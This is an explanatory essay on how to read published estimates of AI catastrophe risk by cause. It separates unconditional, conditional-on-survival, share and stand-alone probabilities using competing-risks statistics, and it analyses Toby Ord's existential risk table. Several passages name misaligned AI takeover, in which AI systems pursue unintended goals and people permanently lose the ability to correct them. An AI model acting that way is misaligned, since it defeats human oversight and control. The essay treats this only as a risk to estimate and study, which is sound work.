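# Conditional and unconditional probabilities in published estimates of AI risk by cause

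## What a published AI risk figure can report

Published estimates of AI risk often take a form such as "the risk from misuse is X%". The researchers and forecasters behind them take the risk that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity as a whole and divide it among the pathways by which that could happen. Two pathways get most of the attention. In a misaligned takeover, AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control over humanity's future. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe, including by seizing power with it.

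The sentence has four possible meanings, and the same view of the future can give quite different values of X depending on which is meant. Aird (2020) gathered published estimates of existential risk into a public database, with unconditional and conditional figures on separate sheets, but warns that it is often hard to be sure what an estimator was estimating or under what conditions. Most of the conditions on the second sheet are events that must happen, such as a nuclear war or the arrival of human-level AI. For misuse, the important condition is that a takeover has not already happened.

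### One hundred futures

Take 100 equally likely futures and suppose that takeover and misuse are the only two pathways. Misaligned takeover comes first, and it happens in 60 of the futures. In the remaining 40 people still control their AI systems, and misuse ends 30% of those, which is 12. The other 28 avoid catastrophe. (These are round numbers for the sake of the arithmetic and nobody's actual forecast.)

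T is a catastrophe by takeover, M is a catastrophe by misuse, and C is a catastrophe by either pathway. P(M ∣ C) is the probability of M given C, and P₀ is a probability in a hypothetical world where no other pathway exists.

| Kind of figure | What it means for misuse | In symbols | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional probability | The chance, across all futures within the stated period, that catastrophe comes by misuse | P(M) | 12/100 = 12% |
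| Conditional-on-survival probability | The chance of catastrophe by misuse, given that no earlier pathway has already caused one | P(M ∣ not T) | 12/40 = 30% |
| Share given catastrophe | The chance that misuse was the cause, given that a catastrophe happened | P(M ∣ C) | 12/72 ≈ 17% |
| Stand-alone probability | The chance of catastrophe by misuse in a world without any other pathway | P₀(M) | 30%, but only if the pathways are independent |

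The same 12 futures are 12% of all 100 futures, 30% of the 40 that escape takeover, and 17% of the 72 that end badly. Two people who quote 12% and 30% may therefore have the same estimates of the underlying risks.

An unconditional 12% for misuse does not mean an 88% chance of safety, because 60 of those 88 futures end in a takeover. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* contains the same caution about patients, since a patient who has not died of the disease under study may have died of another one. The share due to misuse does not measure how large the danger is, and it would still be 17% if takeover happened in 0.6% of futures and misuse in 0.12%.

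The conditional 30% can be multiplied by the 40% chance of escaping takeover, giving 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12, even if the two pathways are related. The 30% already describes the futures that escaped, whatever made them escape. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a failure-mode analysis of AI risk, makes the same point about its own accounting: the multiplication rule doesn't assume independence, and branches treated as mutually exclusive may still have causes that interact.

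### Why the stand-alone figure needs more than counting

Independence matters for the stand-alone probability of misuse, which the tally doesn't give. The 40 futures without a takeover show how often misuse occurs in those 40. The stand-alone probability also depends on how often misuse would have occurred in the other 60 if there had been no takeover.

If takeover futures are as prone to misuse as the rest, misuse would also have ended 30% of the 60, or 18. Adding the original 12 gives 30 out of 100. But if takeovers happen mostly in worlds where companies race each other and hand out powerful systems carelessly, and terrorists can obtain one more easily in those worlds, misuse might have ended half of the 60. The stand-alone figure would then be 42%. At the extremes, misuse would have ended none or all of the 60, so the tally is consistent with any stand-alone probability from 12% to 72%.

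The risks of misalignment and misuse may not be independent. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that a misuse catastrophe involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most intellectual work, seems to require a sufficiently aligned AGI. Operators who cannot get a system to act reliably on their goals cannot use it to set up a dictatorship. Success at alignment would then make AI takeover less likely and misuse more feasible. The paper treats this as a tradeoff that depends on context and needs empirical study, and rejects the stronger claim that it is an inescapable dilemma provable from the concepts alone. The argument is also specific to AGI. A much weaker model that helps someone build a pathogen has to follow instructions too, but it may be far from capable of a takeover.

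Unlike the other figures, the stand-alone figure P₀(M) therefore has no definite value until the estimator specifies what "remove takeover" means. It could mean that alignment research succeeded, in which case the 60 futures would contain obedient and very capable AI, and misuse might end more than 30% of them. It could also mean that nobody built systems capable of taking over, in which case misuse might end fewer.

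Statisticians long ago met the same difficulty in the study of competing risks, where one event prevents another. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, use the example of prostate cancer, which can no longer kill a man who has died of heart disease. They distinguish the "crude risk" of death from the cancer, with heart disease left in place, from the "net risk" that would have been observed if heart disease had somehow been eliminated. Crude risk corresponds to the unconditional probability and net risk to the stand-alone one. For cases with three or more causes, *Statistical Modeling of HIV, Tuberculosis, and Hepatitis B Transmission in Ghana* uses the term "partial crude probability" for the chance of death from one cause after some other risk is removed. The counterpart for AI would be a misuse figure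 that assumes the risk of takeover has been removed but every other danger remains.

Kalager, Adami and colleagues (2021), in *Cancer outcomes research*, recommend real-world (crude) probabilities for planning health services and hypothetical-world (net) probabilities for comparing populations. They note that net survival assumes, among other things, that deaths from cancer and from other causes are independent, conditional on what the analyst has adjusted for. They also warn against reading a ten-year net survival of 75% as the proportion of real patients who live ten years, since net survival describes a hypothetical world in which patients can die only from the cancer.

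If two groups of patients have the same cancer hazard, the group with more deaths from other causes will have fewer cancer deaths, because more of its patients die of something else first. The same effect can appear in AI forecasts. Suppose two forecasters both think misuse would end 30% of the futures in which AI doesn't take over. One puts takeover at 60% and reports 12% for misuse. The other puts takeover at 10% and reports 27%. The second forecaster's figure for misuse is more than twice the first's, though they disagree only about takeover.

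### What counts as misuse, takeover and catastrophe

The arithmetic assumes that every catastrophe falls under exactly one heading, but published definitions make catastrophes hard to sort this way. The usual test for misuse is intent. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that writers often use this test to divide AI risks into accidents and misuse, and gives an attacker who uses a capable model to make a biological weapon as a typical case of misuse. The International AI Safety Report 2026 has a similar category, "malicious use", which Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises as intentionally using AI to cause harm. This category is broader than misuse in the sense above because it includes harm far short of a catastrophe. It may also be narrower in one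 way, since the examples in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* include crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks, but not a group using AI to seize a state.

In a misaligned takeover, AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, and people permanently lose the ability to correct them. The International AI Safety Report lists loss of control under "malfunctions", along with ordinary unreliability, so a figure for malfunctions would cover more than takeover.

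Some catastrophes fit neither pathway. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists examples that give an idea of the last two. An AI system might sincerely try to follow its operator's wishes and make a catastrophic error, or a system with no aims of its own might destabilise the nuclear strategies of rival states. Adding a pathway changes the shares even if the number of misuse futures stays the same. If mistakes ended 8 of the 28 safe futures in the example, misuse would still have an unconditional probability of 12%, but its share would fall from 17% to 15%, because 80 futures would now end in catastrophe.

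The word "catastrophe" also has different meanings in different sources. Chin calls a risk catastrophic if it could cause widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the social and political order. An existential catastrophe is much worse. Toby Ord, the philosopher whose estimates Aird discusses, defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse without recovery, or a dystopia without escape. It can also happen without a single initial disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* has a separate branch for outcomes such as gradual and permanent disempowerment, which can occur without a civilisation-scale catastrophe along the way.

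Extinction is the narrowest of these outcomes and means that no humans are left. A takeover that leaves billions of people alive with no say over their future is an existential catastrophe but not an extinction, so a person's figure for extinction by takeover should never exceed their figure for existential catastrophe by takeover. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an essay against quoting a single probability of "doom", imagines two people who both think disempowerment is very likely. One puts the chance of doom at 90% and the other at 5%, because the second counts only killing as doom.

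### Why one catastrophe can prevent another

Extinction prevents later catastrophes because nobody remains to misuse anything. After a lasting takeover there may still be people, but they no longer control the AI systems and so cannot use them to cause a catastrophe. The reverse also holds. If a small group uses AI to impose a permanent dictatorship, humanity's potential is already lost. If the AI systems later escaped the dictators' control, that would be a new disaster for the people living under the dictatorship, but that future would already be counted as misuse.

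The pathways are no longer mutually exclusive if milder catastrophes count. An AI-assisted pandemic that kills five million people is a catastrophe by Chin's standard, but a takeover could still follow it. Young and colleagues mention the medical parallel, in which a man diagnosed with prostate cancer can still die of something else, but a man who dies of something else first can no longer be diagnosed. One future can therefore contain both a misuse catastrophe and a takeover, so the probabilities of the pathways can add up to more than the total risk. The 100-futures example holds only for catastrophes that are final.

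The word "earlier" adds an assumption about timing. Young and colleagues define each patient's outcome by whichever event comes first, which a hospital can look up. No comparable record exists for AI catastrophes, so anyone who gives a figure conditional on survival has to assume an order. The example puts takeover first in every future. One could instead assume that terrorists would misuse AI before any system became able to take over, and the figures would then have to be recalculated. Presumably, takeover would come first in some futures and misuse in others, and a gradual loss of control has no obvious date to compare with that of another event.

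A figure may also be conditional on advanced AI being built or on a time limit. *P(misalignment x-risk|AGI) is small*, for example, gives a probability conditional on AGI arriving by 2070.

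## Converting between conditional and unconditional figures

Readers can convert a figure that is conditional on AGI arriving by 2070 into an unconditional one by multiplying it by the chance that AGI arrives by then, assuming the catastrophe can't happen without AGI. For a figure conditional on survival, the multiplier is the chance that no earlier pathway has caused a catastrophe, so converting a figure for misuse also requires a figure for takeover.

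### Pathways in a fixed order

Call the probability of takeover c₁ and the probability of misuse, given no takeover, c₂. If takeover comes first:

- unconditional probability of takeover = c₁
- unconditional probability of misuse = (1 − c₁) × c₂
- total risk = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)
- share due to misuse = (1 − c₁) × c₂ ÷ total risk

The formula for total risk works because a future avoids catastrophe only if it avoids takeover and then misuse. In the 100 futures, c₁ is 0.6 and c₂ is 0.3, so the total risk is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72. The other formulas give the same 12% and 17% for misuse as before.

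More pathways only make the multiplication longer. Suppose there are n of them in a known order, and cₖ is the probability of catastrophe by pathway k given that none of the earlier ones has caused one. Write pₖ for the unconditional probability of pathway k and R for the total risk. Then:

pₖ = cₖ × (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…(1 − cₖ₋₁)

R = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…(1 − cₙ)

share of pathway k = pₖ ÷ R

For a case with three pathways, let mistakes come last and end 8 of the 28 futures that escape both takeover and misuse.

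| Pathway | Futures still open | Conditional on survival | Unconditional | Share given catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 100 | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| Misuse | 40 | 30% | 12% | 15% |
| Mistakes | 28 | 29% | 8% | 10% |
| Total | | | 80% | 100% |

Misuse and mistakes are about equally likely to end a future that reaches them, but mistakes end fewer futures overall because fewer reach them. The conditional figures can add up to more than 100%, and here they total 119%, because each is a percentage of a different number of futures. The unconditional figures could never add up to more than 100%.

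Each conditional estimate has to assume that none of the earlier pathways has happened. The 29% for mistakes assumes that neither takeover nor misuse has happened. A forecaster who ruled out only takeover would give 20%, because the same 8 futures would be counted out of the 40 without takeover. Multiplying that 20% by the 28% chance of surviving both earlier pathways would give 5.6% instead of 8%.

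### Converting back

Let E be the combined unconditional probability of all the earlier pathways. The reverse conversion is:

cₖ = pₖ ÷ (1 − E)

Demographers use the same division when they split a life table by cause of death. In MEASURE Evaluation's *Construction of Multiple-Decrement Life Tables*, the chance that a person of a given age dies of a particular cause within the next interval is the number of deaths from that cause during the interval divided by the number of people alive when it begins.

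Converting between the two figures requires knowing which pathways come earlier and how likely they are. An unconditional 12% for misuse could correspond to a conditional 12% if no pathway comes earlier, or to a conditional 100% if takeover comes first in the other 88% of futures. A conditional 30% could correspond to an unconditional figure anywhere from almost zero to 30%.

The ratio of the conditional figure to the unconditional one grows with E, the probability of the earlier risk. It is 1.01 when E is 1%, 1.11 at 10%, 2 at 50% and 10 at 90%. Someone who thinks takeover is very unlikely can more or less ignore the distinction, but for someone who puts takeover at 90%, a conditional figure of 30% corresponds to an unconditional figure of 3%.

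Shares need a separate piece of information, the total risk.

| Known figure for pathway k | Figure wanted | Formula | Extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional on survival, cₖ | Unconditional | cₖ × (1 − E) | E |
| Unconditional, pₖ | Conditional on survival | pₖ ÷ (1 − E) | E |
| Unconditional, pₖ | Share | pₖ ÷ R | R |
| Share | Unconditional | share × R | R |
| Share | Conditional on survival | share × R ÷ (1 − E) | R and E |

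The stand-alone probability is missing from this table because it also depends on how the pathways are related.

### Reversing the order

Suppose a forecaster gives takeover a 60% chance and misuse a 30% chance, each provided that nothing else has ended the future first, but doesn't say which comes first. If takeover comes first, its unconditional probability is 60%, and that of misuse is 30% of the remaining 40%, or 12%. If misuse comes first, its unconditional probability is 30%, and that of takeover is 60% of the remaining 70%, or 42%.

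| | Takeover first | Misuse first |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover, unconditional | 60% | 42% |
| Misuse, unconditional | 12% | 30% |
| Total risk | 72% | 72% |
| Share due to misuse | 17% | 42% |

The total stays the same because 0.4 × 0.7 equals 0.7 × 0.4. The share due to misuse rises from 17% to 42%, even though the forecaster hasn't changed either original number.

If the takeover and misuse pathways are independent, then out of 100 futures, takeover alone would happen in 42, misuse alone in 12, and neither in 28. In the other 18, either would happen if the other didn't prevent it by coming first, so the outcome depends on the order. If takeover came first in half of those 18 and misuse in the other half, the unconditional figures would be 51% for takeover and 21% for misuse.

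Keeping 60% and 30% after reversing the order is an assumption. The 30% originally applied only to the 40 futures without a takeover, but after the reversal it applies to all 100. A forecaster who thinks futures without a takeover are unusually prone to misuse should choose a figure below 30%. One could instead keep the unconditional figures at 60% and 12%. The figure for misuse, which now comes first, would then drop to 12%, and the conditional figure for takeover would rise to 60 ÷ 88, or about 68%.

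### Both risks at once

A fixed order is convenient but not very realistic. Terrorists could misuse AI in the same years that a takeover is possible, in which case the forecaster needs a rate for each danger.

Statisticians call this rate the cause-specific hazard. Austin, Lee and Fine (2016), in *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data in the Presence of Competing Risks*, define it as the instantaneous rate of one kind of event among subjects who have not yet had any of the events. For pathway k at time t, it is:

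hₖ(t) = the limit, as Δ shrinks to zero, of P(catastrophe by pathway k between t and t + Δ ∣ no catastrophe before t) ÷ Δ

This is a conditional-on-survival probability for a very short interval, divided by the length of the interval. The corresponding unconditional figure is the cumulative incidence function, the probability that a catastrophe has happened by time t and that pathway k caused it. *Semiparametric regression and risk prediction with competing risks data* gives the standard formula, which in simpler notation is:

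Fₖ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) hₖ(u) du

S(u) is the probability that no catastrophe of any kind has happened by time u. It equals e raised to the power of minus the total hazard accumulated from all pathways up to u. The integral multiplies S(u) by pathway k's hazard rate at each moment and adds up the results, which is the same multiplication as before, repeated over very short steps.

The calculation is easy to do by hand in steps of a decade. Suppose that in each decade, takeover ends 20% and misuse ends 10% of the futures still open at the start of that decade.

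| Decade | Open at start | Takeover | Misuse | Open at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| 2 | 70 | 14 | 7 | 49 |
| 3 | 49 | 9.8 | 4.9 | 34.3 |
| Total | | 43.8 | 21.9 | |

After thirty years, the cumulative incidence of misuse is 21.9%. Misuse poses the same risk to a surviving future in every decade, but it ends fewer futures each decade because fewer remain. It accounts for one third of the futures ended in every decade because its rate is always half that of takeover.

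The two dangers in the earlier example, takeover at 60% and misuse at 30%, can also act over the same period. Suppose each figure is the chance that the danger would end a future over thirty years if it acted alone, and that the hazards are constant and independent. The hazards are then about 3.1% a year for takeover and 1.2% a year for misuse. The total risk is again 72%, with about 52 points from takeover and about 20 from misuse. The misuse figure lies between the 12 points it gets when it comes last and the 30 it gets when it comes first. It would be closer to 30 if most of the danger of misuse fell in the early years, and closer to 12 if most of it fell late.

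Conditions that sound almost the same can have different denominators. "Given no catastrophe so far" leaves 70 futures at the start of the second decade, and misuse ends 7 of them, or 10%. "Given no misuse catastrophe so far" leaves 90, because it also includes the 20 that takeover has already ended, so the same 7 are only 7.8%. The second kind of rate is called the subdistribution hazard. Austin and colleagues recommend it for predicting how often an event will happen, because it is directly linked to the cumulative incidence, but they prefer the cause-specific hazard for questions about causes.

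Their data on heart failure patients show how far apart the two can be. Patients who also had cancer had a lower incidence of cardiac death (a subdistribution hazard ratio of 0.82) because more of them died of other causes first. Among patients who were still alive, cancer made almost no difference to the rate of cardiac death (a ratio of 0.96), but it raised the rate of death from other causes by 85%.

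### Why separate estimates can add up to too much

Medical researchers often follow patients who move away or are still alive when the study ends. The Kaplan-Meier method, which dates from 1958, estimates survival despite these gaps. Each time a patient dies, it multiplies the estimated survival by the fraction of patients then under observation who did not die. It stops counting patients once they drop out. Statisticians call these patients "censored", and the method assumes that they have the same future risk as those who remain.

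Problems arise when researchers treat death from another cause as dropping out of the study. *On the Mathematics of Competing Risks* (Birnbaum, 1979) illustrates this with eight subjects. Four die, at times 0.8, 3.1, 5.4 and 9.2, and the other four leave observation at 1.0, 2.7, 7.0 and 12.1. Estimated survival falls to 7/8, then 7/10, 21/40 and finally 21/80. One minus the last figure is about 74%.

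Now suppose that the four who left had died of a second cause. Only half of the subjects then died of the first cause, so the 74% estimate is far too high. The excess builds up over successive deaths. At time 3.1, five subjects remain and one dies, so the method cuts the estimated survival by a fifth, which is 17.5 percentage points. One death among the original eight subjects accounts for only 12.5 of those points. The other 5 come from deaths that the method assumes among the two subjects who had already left.

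The same procedure gives 52% for the second cause by time 9.2. The two estimates sum to 126%, although only seven of the eight subjects (87.5%) have died by then.

In larger studies the effect is smaller but still considerable. Austin and colleagues followed 16,237 patients in Ontario for five years after a hospital admission for heart failure. Of these, 5,970 died of cardiovascular causes and 4,245 of other causes. The cumulative incidence of cardiovascular death was 36.8% (5,970 divided by 16,237), while one minus the Kaplan-Meier survival estimate for cardiovascular death was 43.0%. The Kaplan-Meier survival figures for the two causes should multiply to the overall survival of 37%, which implies a corresponding figure of about 35% for death from other causes. The 43% and 35% would sum to about 78%, though only 63% of the patients died.

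Austin and colleagues stress that this overstatement occurs even if the two causes are independent. In that case, one minus Kaplan-Meier is a good estimate of the net probability, which is the chance of dying of a cause if there were no others, but it still overstates how many patients will die of that cause. They suggest that competing events deserve serious attention once they affect more than 10% of subjects, and many people put the risk of takeover above 10%.

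There are no survival data on AI catastrophes, but a forecaster can make the same mistake when calculating by hand. Compounding the 10% risk of misuse per decade over thirty years gives 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. The table above has 21.9% because it leaves out futures that takeover has already ended. Compounding the 20% risk of takeover in the same way gives 48.8%. The two results add up to 75.9%, but the total risk is 65.7%.

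### Crude, net and partial crude probabilities

The question of what would happen without one of the risks is much older than the Kaplan-Meier method. Birnbaum recounts that the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli took it up in the eighteenth century, during a debate about smallpox inoculation. Bernoulli started from a life table that covered deaths from all causes, including smallpox, and estimated what it would look like without smallpox. In the original table, 598 of 1,300 newborns were still alive at age 20, and he calculated that 678 would have been alive without smallpox.

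Bernoulli got this number by assuming that people saved from smallpox would die of other causes at the same rate as everybody else. If smallpox mostly killed frail children who would soon have died anyway, the gain would have been smaller.

The biostatistician C. L. Chiang later generalized such calculations using crude (unconditional), net (stand-alone) and partial crude (one risk left out, the rest kept) probabilities. Because net and partial crude probabilities are difficult to estimate directly in a human population, *Statistical Modeling of HIV, Tuberculosis, and Hepatitis B Transmission in Ghana* uses Chiang's method to derive them from the crude ones.

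The conversion assumes that the risks act independently and that each accounts for a constant fraction of the total hazard throughout the period. Under those assumptions the fraction equals the pathway's share given catastrophe. If the chance of avoiding every catastrophe is 1 − R, the chance of avoiding pathway k on its own is 1 − R raised to the power of that share. This gives:

net probability of k = 1 − (1 − R)^(pₖ ÷ R)

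partial crude probability of k, with pathway j removed = pₖ ÷ (R − pⱼ) × [1 − (1 − R)^((R − pⱼ) ÷ R)]

If takeover, misuse and mistakes are all risks at the same time, with unconditional probabilities of 60%, 12% and 8%, the total risk is 80%. The formulas give the following figures for misuse.

| Kind of probability | Risks left in place | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Crude | Takeover, misuse and mistakes | 12% |
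| Partial crude | Misuse and mistakes | 19.9% |
| Net | Misuse only | 21.4% |

When takeover came first in every future, the same 12 misuse futures gave a stand-alone figure of 30%, also under independence. The figure is lower here because misuse also had some time to cause a catastrophe in the futures that takeover eventually ended, and it still caused only 12. Two people who agree on the crude figures and on independence can therefore get different stand-alone figures if they assume different timings.

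### Why outcomes cannot reveal independence

Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that no amount of data on each subject's time and cause of death can show whether the assumption of independence is true.

The proof assigns each subject a potential survival time for each risk, the age at which the subject would die if that risk were the only one. Observers see only the shortest of these times and which risk it belongs to. Tsiatis showed that a set of independent risks could produce exactly any pattern of observed ages and causes of death, however strongly the real risks depend on each other. The hazards of these independent risks are the cause-specific hazards from the data.

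A model with independent risks can always fit the data, so a good fit is not evidence that the risks are independent. Tsiatis remarks that researchers fairly often end empirical studies by expressing satisfaction with such a fit.

The error can be large. In an example adapted from the paper, the first of two risks would kill animals at a constant rate of 0.1 per unit of time if it acted alone, so 37% would survive to age 10. But the risks are related, so when both are present, animals still alive at age t die of the first at a rate of 0.1 + 0.02t. Even with perfect data, an analyst who assumed independence would conclude that only 14% would survive the first risk alone to age 10.

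Something similar could happen with AI. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that misuse requires a sufficiently aligned AGI. If so, misuse may be more common in futures that escape takeover than it would be in the others if takeover were removed. A stand-alone estimate of misuse risk based on the futures that escape takeover would then be too high, unless "removing takeover" means that alignment succeeded in the other futures too.

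Observed outcomes do limit what the probability of a risk acting alone could be, and Birnbaum presents inequalities, due to Arthur Peterson, that give those limits. In the 100 futures with two pathways, the inequalities put the stand-alone probability of misuse between 12% and 72%, the same range as the simple tally. Knowing the exact date of every catastrophe would not narrow that range for the period as a whole. Bedford and Meilijson, in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, describe Peterson's bounds as pointwise sharp, which means that the data alone cannot give a tighter limit at any single time.

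Recovering the stand-alone risks requires information from elsewhere. Birnbaum returns to Tsiatis's example and shows that an analyst who knew the mathematical form of the dependence could recover them. Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, found conditions under which data on subjects' characteristics also make this possible, for two common families of models. Neither method is much use for AI, because nobody knows the form of the dependence between takeover and misuse, and there is no population of comparable worlds whose characteristics researchers could measure.

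Some statisticians prefer to avoid potential survival times. *Understanding competing risks* lists three common complaints: researchers generally can't identify how the times depend on each other, the times are hypothetical, and it is disputed whether they help answer the original question. Cause-specific hazards avoid the first two problems, since researchers can estimate them from what happens. But *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* cautions that this doesn't mean the hazards show what would happen if the competing event were removed.

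A record of every catastrophe in ten thousand reruns of history would be enough to determine the unconditional probabilities, the conditional probabilities and the shares, but not the stand-alone probability of misuse.

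## Toby Ord's table of existential risks

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) contains a table of his personal estimates of the chance that each of eleven sources will cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* came out the same year, and its author knew of no other single source of estimates that was nearly as comprehensive. The rows below follow the copy in Aird's database.

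| Source of catastrophe | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
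| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| Total | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |

"Anthropogenic" means caused by humans. The "other" row covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. The table has no row for AI misuse, and its rows don't quite add up to its total.

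### What the figures cover

Ord's estimates are for existential catastrophes, but people often quote them as odds of extinction. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin introduced the column as the chance of human extinction. A talk published by the Australian Treasury (2026) also presents the 1 in 6 as the chance of extinction. Ord described the 1 in 6 to Wiblin as the chance that humanity fails to get through the century with its potential intact.

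In a later exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord said his working assumption for risks such as nuclear war and supervolcanoes was that a collapse of civilisation was about ten times as likely as direct extinction, but had a 90% chance of being followed by recovery. The two routes therefore contributed about equally to the existential risk. For nuclear war, that would mean roughly a 0.05% chance of direct extinction and a 0.5% chance of collapse, one tenth of which would be permanent. Direct extinction would then account for only about half of the 0.1% in the table.

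In the interview, Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, which may be well before anybody dies. For an asteroid, this might be the last day on which launching a deflection mission or starting to stockpile food could still have helped. Climate change could therefore cause an existential catastrophe within the 100 years even if the collapse came later. The same rule determines, at least in principle, which of two competing catastrophes came first. If an AI takeover became unavoidable in 2060 and an engineered plague killed everyone in 2065, the takeover would be the earlier catastrophe.

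Ord's estimates also allow for humanity's response to the risks. If people went on mostly ignoring them, he would put the total at about 1 in 3, but he expects clearer signs of danger, including near misses, to prompt enough action to halve that. He told Wiblin and colleagues that a probability normally means a best guess of the chance that something happens, and that an estimate conditional on present trends continuing is much less clear. His published total of 1 in 6 is therefore not conditional on any particular level of human effort, while the 1 in 3 assumes business as usual. Another person's business-as-usual estimate of 1 in 3 would agree with Ord's, even though it is twice his published total.

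Ord writes in the caption that each estimate could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower. For unaligned AI, which he puts at 10%, this gives a range from 3.3% to 30%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* calls a factor of 3 surprisingly precise for a subject where even the order of magnitude may be uncertain. The largest estimates could also be too high by a much bigger factor than they could be too low, since the true risk from AI could be a hundred times lower than 10% but not a hundred times higher.

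### Adding up the rows

If the rows are unconditional probabilities, the total should be their sum, which is 19.0%, or 1 in 5.3.

If each row is instead conditional on surviving the rows before it, the total comes from multiplying the chances of escape, as in the conversion formulas. Leaving out the two smallest risks, which make no visible difference, this gives:

1 − 0.9 × (29/30)² × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999² ≈ 0.178

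That is 17.8%, or 1 in 5.6, whatever order the risks come in. Independent stand-alone probabilities give the same total because the multiplication is identical, so the total could not show which reading is right even if the table's figures were exact.

| If the rows are | They combine to |
|---|---|
| Unconditional probabilities | 19.0% |
| Conditional on survival, in a fixed order | 17.8% |
| Stand-alone probabilities, independent | 17.8% |
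| Stand-alone probabilities, related in some way | 10% to 19.0% |
| Shares given catastrophe | Impossible, since they don't sum to 100% |
| Total that Ord gives | 16.7% |

Ord's total is lower than either of the two calculated figures. Stand-alone risks could produce this total if the catastrophes tended to occur in the same futures. That is plausible, since a world that handles biotechnology carelessly may well handle AI carelessly too. At the extreme, every other catastrophe would occur only in futures where AI would have caused one anyway, and the total would be 10%.

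But rounding explains the gap equally well. Someone who rounds to whole-number odds would write "1 in 6" for anything from 15.4% to 18.2%. The 17.8% falls inside that range and the 19.0% falls outside it, but the rows are rounded too, so this is not good evidence against the unconditional reading. A person might write "1 in 30" for anything between 1 in 25 and 1 in 35. If engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks were both 1 in 35, the sum would be 18.0%, which rounds to 1 in 6. If the AI figure were 1 in 13 and the others stayed the same, the sum would be 16.7%.

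Ord quite possibly rounded 1 in 13 to 1 in 10. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave in February 2024, he said he had rounded the figures, usually to the nearest factor of 10. A commenter on *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* had already suspected this from the caption. Rounding to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale can change a number by a factor of up to about 3.2 (the square root of 10), which is close to Ord's factor of 3. Some rows are more finely rounded, since neither 30 nor 50 is a power of ten, but none is precise enough to settle a disagreement of one or two percentage points.

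Ord's uncertainty is separate from the discrepancy, because someone who is unsure of every row can still add up their best guesses correctly. But the discrepancy looks trivial next to that uncertainty, since moving the AI row alone through its stated range would raise the sum from 12.3% to 39.0%.

### How Ord arrived at the rows

Ord's explanations are better evidence than the arithmetic that the figures in his table are unconditional. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he got the 10% for AI by multiplying a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity loses control of its future. For nuclear war, he multiplied a 5% chance of full-scale war by a 2% chance that such a war would end human potential. In both cases, he turned a conditional probability into an unconditional one. Aird lists the table's figures on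 his sheet of unconditional estimates, and the 20% and 2% on his conditional sheet.

This multiplication may not remove every condition. The 20% assumes that very intelligent AI exists, and multiplying by 50% removes that condition. But the 50% is based partly on the views of AI experts and the public about when such systems will arrive. If those people were imagining a century in which research continues undisturbed, the 10% would be conditional on no other catastrophe coming first, and allowing for all the other risks in the table would lower it to about 9.1%.

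Chapter 6 of the book also suggests that the table's figures are unconditional. Ord writes there that the importance of an existential risk can usually be treated as the amount it contributes to total risk, and contributions to a total are most naturally unconditional probabilities. When risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, he would divide the world's resources in proportion to those contributions. The EA Forum's *Total existential risk* states that such comparisons assume existential risks differ in probability but not in severity. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, a critique of this way of dividing up the subject, also takes the book to be measuring contributions, but it describes the hazards as "quasi-independent", which would also fit stand-alone figures. Wiblin described the 1 in 6 as the sum of the rows and Ord did not correct him, though a host's summary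 in conversation is weak evidence.

The rows are therefore probably unconditional, but none of these remarks covers the possibility that one catastrophe prevents another. The difference between conditional and unconditional figures hardly matters for Ord's own numbers. He puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. If that figure is conditional on surviving every other risk in the table, the unconditional one is about 1 in 35. If it is unconditional and all the other risks come first, the conditional one is about 1 in 25. A person would round either result to 1 in 30.

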